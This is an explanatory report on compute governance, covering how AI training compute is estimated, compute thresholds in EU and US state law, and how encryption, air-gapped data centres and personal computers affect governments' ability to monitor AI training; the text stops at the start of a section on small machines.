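# Monitoring AI Training: Encryption, Personal Computers and the Detection of Air-Gapped Systems

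## How AI training is measured and why governments look at computing power

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power ("compute") that its developers use. Companies build the most capable AI models in data centres that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips, so a government that knows who has those chips, where they are and what they run also knows a good deal about who is building which models. Several laws already rely on this approach, as do proposals for treaties under which states would check one another's AI projects, much as international inspectors check nuclear plants. All of these schemes require monitoring, which a developer can evade by encrypting its traffic, using machines that no authority has on record, or disconnecting a data centre from the internet.

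### Training, fine-tuning and inference

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, or weights, which are set by a computation called a training run. To train a language model, the software feeds in a passage of text, and the model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The software compares this prediction with the actual next token, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After weeks or months of training on trillions of tokens, the model can write code or answer questions. It is stored as a file, which anyone who obtains it can copy.

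After the main training run, known as pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller, chosen material so that it follows instructions or does a particular job well. In reinforcement learning, a related method, the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Sastry, Heim and colleagues wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that these later stages typically take much less computing than pre-training. The gap has narrowed since then because developers have moved a lot of computing into reinforcement learning.

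Inference is the use of the finished model to produce outputs. The parameters stay fixed, and a single running copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. But popular models serve millions of people, so the total computing power used is large. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from Amazon's cloud business and from the chip designer NVIDIA that put inference at 80 to 90% of AI work. The same chips can do both training and inference, so finding a building full of them does not show that anyone is training a model there. On those figures, most of the work inside is probably inference.

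### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total for a run is its training compute. (Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Most legal limits apply to the total, not the speed.) For a language model the standard estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from the steps described above. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

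Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the training compute of some well-known models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the formula, dividing that total by six times the parameter count gives about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those N is the number of active parameters. That is partly why the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which has more total parameters than Llama, took less than a tenth as much compute, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula covers only pre-training, so compute for reinforcement learning has to be counted separately.

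A developer knows N and D. An outsider often knows neither, and has to reason from the hardware:

time = C / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. A reasonable figure for a large run is 40%, with the rest lost while chips wait for data from memory or from other chips. The NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip, has a peak speed of about 990 teraFLOP/s, or 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation it does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, so a single H100 would take 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 800 years, to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP.

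Nobody trains on one chip, of course. The same sum for larger numbers of H100s, if utilisation holds at 40%, gives:

| H100 chips | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 years | 8,000 years |
| 1,000 | 292 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 292 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

These figures are rough. The H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve all the times in the table for a developer who can train that way. Newer chips are faster still, so analysts convert mixed hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same capacity.

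### Why computing power

The case for regulating compute starts from its link to what models can do. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow, a pattern called a scaling law, and developers have spent more on training as a result. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months, a 350-million-fold rise over 13 years. Over the same period, the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled only about every two years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, which need bigger buildings and more electricity.

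According to the same paper, four properties make compute governable. The first is that it is *detectable*, because of that physical bulk. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, such as one that Amazon announced in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, and the halls that house such clusters can cover several football fields. Compute is also *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip running one person's job is not available for another's. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because they are easy to copy once published, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

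Compute is *quantifiable*, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, while nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent. It also comes from *few suppliers*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief that repeats the four properties.

Detectability is the weakest of the four, and Sastry and colleagues qualify it themselves. Operators could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody had yet shown this for an AI supercomputer when they wrote. Spreading training over many sites would also weaken the argument that size makes it detectable. Quantifiability is limited too, because an inspector can count computing capacity, but this does not show how much of it went into a particular model, which is what most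 of the laws depend on.

### The thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a size of cluster, above which a rule applies. The lowest general threshold now in force is in the EU AI Act. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The classification is only a presumption, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and Article 51(3) of the Act allows the threshold to be changed but gives no formula for changing it.

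The main American thresholds are ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to notify the federal government of training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data such as DNA. In February 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 and one appeared to have reached 10^23. Owners also had to report any cluster in a single data centre that could exceed 10^20 operations per second and had internal links faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100s can perform 10^20 operations per second and, by the table above, could finish a 10^26 run in a month. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and Congress has passed no replacement.

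California and New York also use the 10^26 FLOP threshold in their AI laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register.

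New York's compute total covers the original training plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or material modification by the developer, and it includes operations on whole numbers as well as decimals, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by shifting work from pre-training to later stages or by switching to integer arithmetic. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a company with little revenue would face lighter duties even if its training run were enormous. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that this revenue test, the same as California's, replaced an earlier definition of a large developer based on compute.

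The federal government could still change all this. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill, so that it would override only state laws less strict than the bill. The main federal attempts to displace state AI laws over the past year have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes.

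Because the American states' threshold is ten times Europe's, some models exceed only the European one. Rahman cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 6.6 × 10^25 for its GPT-5 (2025). Both fall between the two thresholds, as does Llama 3.1-405B. DeepSeek-V3 is below both thresholds but above the 10^24 FLOP that one proposed treaty would allow.

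### Finding facilities and checking their use

At present, AI developers mostly check their own figures for the computing power used in training. Ansari reviewed the European, US federal and British arrangements and found that all of them relied on developers' figures, with no independent technical means of confirming that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every training run. That may be good enough for a company with a reputation to protect and employees who might talk, but it plainly isn't between rival governments.

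Verification means closing that gap. A verifier checks whether the operator, the party that runs the computers, is complying with the rules. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed design for a verification system, assumes that the operator is willing to break the rules but only while appearing to comply. With an operator like that, the verifier must answer two separate questions.

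One question is whether an operator has a facility that the verifier does not know about. An unreported site with 1,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in under ten months, but would need eight years for 10^26. The smallest site that the verifier must be able to find therefore depends on the threshold and on how long an operator can keep a site secret. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a stock that inspectors do not know about. He deliberately limits this to data-centre chips because, he argues, policing what people do on their own computers would be ethically unacceptable. As a result, the system does not cover training runs small enough for personal computers.

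The other question is what a known facility is doing. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s might answer customers' queries all year, but a tenth of its chips could train a model past the European threshold in 29 days without the building looking any different. Shavit points out that hardware doesn't reveal a model's purpose either, because a model for social benefit and a model for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. He proposes that chips occasionally record what is in their memory, so that inspectors can later compare these records with the operator's account of its training runs.

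Monitors need to both locate data centers and find out what their chips compute, because doing one well does not make up for failing at the other. Perfect records from every declared chip would not help monitors locate an undeclared data center, and a satellite photograph of that data center would not show what its machines compute.

An air-gapped data centre is harder to monitor because it has no outside network connection. It sends no internet traffic for anyone to observe and no remote reports to a verifier. Its machines may still share a network with one another, so thousands of them can work on a single training run.

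End-to-end encryption, which hundreds of millions of people use in messaging apps every day, scrambles data so that only the communicating parties can read it. An internet provider or any other carrier can still see that data is passing, and roughly how much, but it cannot read the content.

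## What encryption hides from a monitor and what it leaves visible

End-to-end encryption protects data while it travels. Developers can also encrypt data on a disk, or inside a processor while it works, and each type of encryption hides the contents from a different party. Disk encryption does not affect a monitor that relies on internet carriers, because the carriers never had access to the disks.

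### On the network and on the disk

Most web traffic uses TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. The two ends of a connection agree on a key and encrypt everything they then exchange. A carrier between them can still see which addresses are communicating, when, and how much data they exchange. But the server decrypts what it receives, so a cloud company can read files that a customer uploads without encrypting them first, and a court can order the company to hand them over.

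A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts traffic as far as an intermediate server, which forwards it. The local carrier sees only a connection to that server, while the VPN's operator sees where the traffic goes next. End-to-end encryption hides the content of messages even from the company that relays them. The company holds no key, so if ordered to disclose messages, it can give a court only records of who contacted whom, not readable text.

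Disk encryption protects data at rest, so someone who seizes a switched-off drive without the key cannot read it. While the machine is running, its memory holds the key, and whoever controls the machine can read the files. On a rented server, that usually includes the cloud provider. Confidential computing and homomorphic encryption are meant to protect data during processing as well.

| Method | What it protects | Who can no longer read it | Who still can |
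|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Data between a user and a server | Internet carriers | The server's operator |
| VPN | Data and its destination, as far as the VPN's server | The local carrier | The VPN's operator sees the destination |
| End-to-end encryption | Messages between people | Carriers and the messaging company | The people writing to each other |
| Disk encryption | Stored files | Anyone who takes the disk without the key | Whoever controls the running machine |
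| Confidential computing | Data and code during processing | The cloud provider | The customer |
| Homomorphic encryption | The customer's input and the result | The provider that does the computing | The customer |

A state that can tap the carriers can see what they see. It has to get any other information from someone listed in the last column.

The last two methods matter mainly for rented machines. A developer that owns its data centre has no provider to hide from, and a government outside the building can't read the processors whether or not the developer encrypts anything.

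### How confidential computing works on a GPU

AI chips are mostly GPUs, processors that sit beside a server's main processor and take their work from it. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100's generation of chips. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works, since NVIDIA has published only an outline. A job runs roughly like this:

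1. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated on the provider's server. The main processor gives it a temporary key of its own and encrypts everything it writes to memory. The provider's administrators see only the encrypted version.
2. When the GPU starts, a small security processor checks NVIDIA's digital signatures on the chip's internal software before running it.
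3. The virtual machine and the GPU negotiate a shared secret and derive keys from it for the various channels between them.
4. The GPU issues an attestation report, a signed statement of what it is and what software it has loaded. The signature traces back to a unique key that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The customer can check the report before sending any data.
5. During the job, the virtual machine encrypts data and code before they cross the server's wiring, which the provider could tap, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival.

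With TLS for the network and encrypted disks for storage, a customer can keep a model unreadable to the provider from beginning to end.

Gu and colleagues write that data must be unencrypted in the GPU's own memory while the GPU works on it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the newer B200's memory as encrypted too, though they measured speed and did not audit security. The difference hardly matters for a cloud provider, because the memory sits in the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues judge that probing it carries a high risk of destroying the chip. A well-equipped state might have more success attacking the Intel and AMD processors on which the protection depends, because researchers have repeatedly found flaws in them.

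The protection covers secrecy and tampering and leaves availability out. A provider that cannot read a customer's job can still stop it.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at the firm Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with the protection on and off on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its speed, while inference on standard software lost 30 to 40%. Training in 16-bit arithmetic took 10 to 13% longer, and nearly all of the extra time went to encrypting traffic between the GPUs. In 8-bit arithmetic, one training step took 24% longer, going from 14.5 to 18 seconds.

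Older hardware does worse. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a single H100 from Google's cloud and ran two language models on it. Users waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token, and total output fell by about 15% and 17.5%. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1%, because it divides the loss by the slower figure.)

These results don't establish how much confidential computing would slow a large training run, which needs thousands of GPUs in many servers. On the B200 system, confidential mode blocks the direct path that GPUs in different servers normally use to exchange data, so the traffic has to go through each server's main processor. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown, which could well exceed 13% because training depends on constant exchange between chips.

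### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Fully homomorphic encryption needs no trusted chip, because the machine doing the work never holds the key. A customer encrypts numbers in such a way that arithmetic on the encrypted versions carries through to the originals:

Dec(Enc(a) + Enc(b)) ≈ a + b

Dec(Enc(a) × Enc(b)) ≈ a × b

Enc and Dec stand for encryption and decryption. The results are approximate in CKKS, the scheme that AI researchers mostly use. A neural network is largely additions and multiplications, so a server can run a whole model on an encrypted prompt and return an encrypted answer that only the customer can read. Polynomials have to replace the few other functions. Each multiplication also uses up part of an encrypted number's capacity for further computation, which the server has to restore with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

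Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran an 8-billion-parameter model under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). One H100 took 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, cut the time for a prompt of that length to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, the same prompt takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^12 in all, which an H100 at 40% utilisation does in about 5 milliseconds. By that rough estimate, the 94.5-second result is about 18,000 times slower than unencrypted processing.

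Fan and colleagues' system hides the prompt and everything computed from it, but leaves the model, its weights, the length of the prompt and the duration of the job visible to the server.

Encrypted training is at an earlier stage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Felid*, fine-tuned a two-layer language model on a batch of 16 inputs in 650 seconds, eight times faster than the previous best. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. Ten passes over 4,800 images took 49 minutes on a GPU, and the network reached 90.35% accuracy, compared with 90.41% for the same network trained without encryption.

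These are real advances, but they do not threaten monitoring at the scale that laws address. If encryption slowed training as much as it slows inference, a run of 10^25 FLOP that takes 10,000 H100s 29 days would take them more than a thousand years. Making up the time with extra hardware would require a data centre more conspicuous than any other on Earth.

### What stays visible

A provider that rents out GPUs knows how many a customer has and for how long, because it bills for them. That is enough to put a ceiling on training compute, even if the work is encrypted. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, so a customer who rented a tenth of that could not have done the run on those chips at that precision and utilisation. The figure is only a ceiling because the customer may have used all those hours for inference.

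Power use and heat also remain visible. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode did not raise the GPUs' power draw and in some cases lowered it slightly, because the chips spent more time waiting for data. A power company would see much the same load either way. However, NVIDIA disables detailed profiling of the chip's activity in confidential mode so that the profiler can't leak protected data. Those readings might otherwise have helped a monitor tell one kind of work from another.

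Payments leave records with banks, chip sellers and electricity suppliers. Encrypting a training run does nothing to them.

Inside a data centre, the provider can also see which machines exchange data. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a tool for companies that rent out GPUs for training and cannot look inside their customers' jobs. The tool uses about a minute of network records to group the GPUs by training job, without reading the data they exchange. This works because a GPU exchanges data only with others in the same job. The tool cannot detect traffic between GPUs in the same server. It is also designed for platforms where customers are known to be training models, whereas a verifier would have to determine whether they are.

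### Does traffic give training away?

An internet carrier sees almost none of the traffic from a training run inside a single building. Most of it passes between chips, over links of 400 gigabits per second or more, and never leaves the building. The data coming in from outside is mainly the training text. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes each, that is 62 terabytes, which would take about six days to download on a 1-gigabit-per-second line. The finished model, at two bytes per parameter, takes up about 810 gigabytes. Many businesses move that much data in backups.

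When training is split among several sites, the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model over the internet, which gives a monitor traffic to look for. Rahman simulated such runs with no more than 16 H100-equivalents at each site and found that a run could pass 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second (Mbps) of traffic per site. That is within the capacity of the average American household connection, which can download at 310 Mbps and upload at 57. A carrier would see only the traffic's volume and routing, and Rahman argues that operators could vary both without slowing the training. He rates monitoring by internet providers "very low" in effectiveness against both states and private developers.

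A training site would stand out somewhat more than that comparison with households suggests, because 310 and 57 Mbps are what a connection can carry, and most home connections sit idle for much of the day. A site that exchanged 40 Mbps around the clock would move about 13 terabytes a month, while a family that streams video at 25 Mbps for four hours every evening uses about 1.4 terabytes. A carrier could therefore pick out heavy, constant users, who might include some training sites but would also include many small firms. The 40 Mbps is an upper figure, and Rahman's numbers also come from a model that extrapolates well beyond published experiments.

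The timing of network traffic may not help a monitor much. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that the machines behind INTELLECT-1, a model that volunteers trained over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. They think data volumes and network addresses might still expose a training run split between cloud companies, but that it would be hard to detect unless the companies shared information.

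Better evidence for what traffic analysis can do comes from a neighbouring field. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by calling a language model over the internet. Using only encrypted traffic, software identified which of ten tasks a group of agents was doing about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With every measure of data size removed, it was still right 54 to 59% of the time, based on the pattern of exchanges. Encrypted traffic can therefore reveal a lot about the activity behind it. But the experiment covered inference, not training, and the software only had to choose among ten known tasks.

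Classifiers of this kind tend to do worse outside the laboratory, a problem that *One task to rule them all* (2025) traces back to research from 2009. Traffic changes over time, so a classifier becomes less accurate unless someone keeps retraining it. Test data can also be misleading. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) examined a popular collection of ordinary and VPN traffic and found that, for several applications, a single label in the packet headers was enough to identify nearly all of the traffic. A classifier can therefore score well on such data without learning anything useful. Some researchers claim to find patterns in the encrypted contents themselves. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, questions these claims because sound encryption shouldn't leave any patterns.

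Even a very good detector would flag mostly innocent lines, because so few lines serve illegal training. Suppose a country has 100 million broadband lines and 50 of them serve an illegal training run. A detector that wrongly flags one innocent line in a thousand would produce about 100,000 false alarms. It could help investigators who already had a short list of suspects. But it looks hopeless as a way of finding suspects in the first place, and Rahman's rating seems about right.

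### Mandated access

Governments have long wanted to see more than the volume and addresses of encrypted traffic. Under mandated access, also called exceptional access, the law requires a company to keep a way to decrypt its customers' data when a court allows it. The United States tried this in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls while the government kept copies of the keys. The following year, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access and still encrypt their calls, and the plan soon collapsed.

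The security objection is that nobody knows how to build a way into encrypted systems that only authorized people can use. *Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 paper by fifteen specialists including Harold Abelson and Ross Anderson, argues that a store of keys attracts spies and criminals, that building in access makes systems more complicated and so more prone to flaws, and that if one government gets a key, others will demand theirs. The objection gained support in 2024, when American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied information the companies had gathered for court-ordered surveillance.

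Police and intelligence agencies reply that no society has ever guaranteed its members a place that a warrant can't reach, and that encryption now provides one to anybody with a phone. They add that technology companies already guard very dangerous secrets, such as the keys that authenticate software updates, and mostly succeed. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, of the British agency GCHQ, proposed that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a conversation without changing the encryption. Critics answered that the company would be deceiving its users about who was listening, and that users would have no reason to trust it.

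The case for weakening encryption is weaker for monitoring AI training than for fighting crime in general. Weakening popular messaging apps would expose hundreds of millions of people in order to find a few training runs. It might not find even those, because a developer linking its own machines can use free encryption software without relying on a company that a court could compel to help.

A government could make a narrower demand, for access only to confidential computing, which involves few chipmakers and mostly business customers. But a secret key to every confidential GPU would expose every model running on one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) want verification to protect models, data and code from theft, and such a key would make theft easier. Rival states would be unlikely to buy the chips. The law can instead require the operator of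 a declared data centre to produce particular records, which leaves everyone else's encryption intact.

### What the plaintext would tell a monitor

If a monitor could read all the traffic between sites in a split training run, it would see mostly long lists of numbers, which are the corrections each site has calculated for the model's parameters. Lists of similar length that recur for weeks would be strong evidence of training. Their length would give some indication of the model's size, though developers compress the lists, by a factor of 150 in Rahman's simulation. The numbers would not directly show how much text the model had been trained on, and without that the monitor couldn't work out the training compute. They also wouldn't reveal in any obvious way what the model is for.

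The code and the training data would be far more useful. A training program normally specifies the number of parameters and the amount of data, which are enough to estimate training compute with the formula C = 6ND. The data would show whether the model was learning from novels or from virus genomes, and so would help indicate its purpose, which Shavit points out that hardware does not reveal.

The monitor would still have to confirm that this program ran and that nothing else ran beside it. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Decryption would give the monitor material for such a check, but even with a recording of all the data that passed between the chips, including the code, nobody has a reliable method for confirming that a cluster did only the work its operator claimed.

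Staff messages need no such analysis, because engineers tell one another what they are training, how large it is and when it will finish. A monitor could learn from a few of these messages what it could not learn from terabytes of parameter updates. But it must first know whose messages to look for, so it must already have a suspect. Baker and colleagues also propose interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers, though they note that nobody can say how well this works against a loyal team. An employee who reports a training run tells the monitor as much as the messages would, without anyone having to break encryption.

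## What can be trained on personal computers, and how fast costs fall

Training on a personal computer leaves very little evidence for monitors. The computer isn't rented, so no provider has a record of its use, and a training run done entirely on one computer creates no traffic between sites. The owner may also have no colleagues who could report the run. The owner's main obstacle is that personal computers are slow, but this becomes less limiting as chips get faster and developers learn to train with less computing.

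### Why private machines go unmonitored

Cloud providers' billing records are among the few monitoring tools that governments could use today, but Ansari notes that these records don't cover computers that people keep on their own premises. An owner also controls all the software on such a computer and can remove any program that an authority might want to run. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) present software they developed to recognise training from a GPU's power draw and similar readings, but it works against an owner only if the chip itself prevents tampering. They add that AI governance proposals generally leave out consumer hardware.

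Shavit leaves consumer hardware out for ethical reasons, but there are practical reasons too. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of gaming graphics cards a year, mostly to gamers. Ansari cites research by Puri, who found that models well below the legal thresholds can pose serious risks, but that limits low enough to catch them would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

A company can buy a server with eight H100s and keep it in a back room. In a year, the server could perform about 10^23 FLOP, roughly the threshold for biological models in President Biden's order. Like a gaming PC, it has no cloud provider, but its H100s, unlike gaming cards, are the kind of chip that tracking schemes are meant to cover.

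### Running, fine-tuning and training from scratch

NVIDIA's RTX 5090 is a top-end gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, and Epoch AI gave its price in 2025 as under $2,500. By NVIDIA's specifications, it performs about 210 teraFLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic used for training, roughly a fifth of an H100's speed. At 40% utilisation, that is 8.4 × 10^13 useful FLOP per second, or 2.6 × 10^21 in a year of continuous use.

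The time formula then gives very different answers for different jobs:

| Job | Compute (FLOP) | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a 1,000-token answer with a 33-billion-parameter model | 6.6 × 10^13 | About 10 seconds |
| Fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10^17 | 1.6 hours |
| Train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | 17 days |
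| Repeat the training of GPT-3 (2020) | 3.15 × 10^23 | 120 years |
| Repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,250 years |
| Reach the European threshold | 10^25 | 3,800 years |

Running a model is easy if it fits on the card. A 33-billion-parameter model fits if it is compressed to about half a byte per parameter. The answer in the top row takes ten seconds, but the arithmetic takes less than one. Most of the time is spent reading the model from memory again for each token.

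Fine-tuning a small model on a personal computer takes an evening. Updating every parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model would need more memory than an RTX 5090 has, so hobbyists usually train a small set of added parameters instead. Ansari reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, but the absolute amount depends on the model. For Llama 3.1-405B, 1% of the pre-training compute would take an RTX 5090 about 140 years.

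Personal computers fail at training models from scratch. Even the times in the last three rows are too short, because they leave out memory limits. During training, a machine must store each parameter, its current correction and a record of past corrections. In a common set-up this takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a 32-gigabyte card has room for around 2 billion parameters, compared with the 175 billion in GPT-3.

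Answering a question with a model takes far less computation than training it. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 33 billion parameters, which is small enough for a compressed copy to run on the card and answer a question in seconds. Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. By the formula C = 6ND, training this model therefore took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take the card some 2,700 years.

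Buying more cards adds computing power, but the system soon becomes too large to count as a personal computer. To reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, an owner would need about 3,800 cards, which would cost over $9 million at Epoch's price and draw more than 2 megawatts. They would probably run below 40% utilisation because gaming cards lack the fast links that join data-centre chips. Many owners could instead pool their machines over the internet. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) divided a small model into blocks so that each machine needed only a few gigabytes of GPU memory. However, the experiments were small, and the paper is a company's account of its own system.

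### How fast training gets cheaper

All of these times are for present hardware and methods, and both improve.

Computing power per dollar grows at a fairly steady rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a rate of about 1.3× a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives 1.5× a year over six decades. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) and Sastry and colleagues both give a doubling time of about two years, or 1.4× a year.

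Researchers disagree much more about algorithmic efficiency, which determines how much compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If it improves 6× a year, a result that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP last year takes 10^24 now. The name is a little misleading, because it covers better training data as well as better algorithms.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. They combined the test results into one capability score per model and related the scores to training compute:

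capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in training compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

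The estimate of 6× a year is uncertain because the value of k comes from only twelve models and depends on their generation. Using only Llama 2 gives about 4× a year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives about 20×. Including statistical error, the range is from 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, got higher figures with a simpler method. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked for models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. Between 2023 and 2025, the training compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16× a year, or 57× using a weighted average. But the figures for individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×, and some of the trend lines went through only two models. Scher forecast a 20×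 decline for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

A critic objected in the comments that Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 had inflated the result, because both used so much compute for what they could do that almost any later model would look efficient beside them. Scher removed both and got 16× and 44×, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections still stand: developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and newer models tend to reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. Even so, the critic agreed that 3× a year was too low and forecast a fall of about 13× over the next year at one capability level.

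Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures catch-up, the speed at which later developers match an ability that another developer has already achieved. Later developers know the ability is possible, and they can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained that way. Catch-up is the more relevant rate for a monitor worried about small developers, but it is weak evidence of what those developers could do without a leader.

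Lower estimates remain common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year, based on a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pooled four estimates and got roughly 3×.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) present some evidence against the high estimates in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used thousands of models to estimate the best score a developer could expect from a given pre-training budget, then checked whether later models beat it. The earlier limits held up well on four of six benchmarks, while mathematics scores kept rising. If the budget needed for every ability were falling sixfold each year, the limits should have risen on all six, although a test on which models already score near the maximum could hide some progress.

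*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal Epoch AI newsletter, reviews most of these estimates and gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Its author, who worked on some of the estimates, says the guess might change from day to day and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", which seems a fair description of the whole field.

Larger estimates usually refer to the price of using a model rather than training one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5× to 10× a year, and *Efficiency vs Capability* cites declines of 9× to 900× for particular tests. Those declines also reflect competition between companies, better chips and extra spending on training to make models cheaper to run. For openly available models, after excluding hardware improvements, better algorithms lower the price by about 3.2× a year.

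### Do small machines get the same gains?

Training costs that fall 6× a year at data-centre scale may fall much more slowly on a gaming card. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the most important algorithmic improvements help large runs more than small ones.

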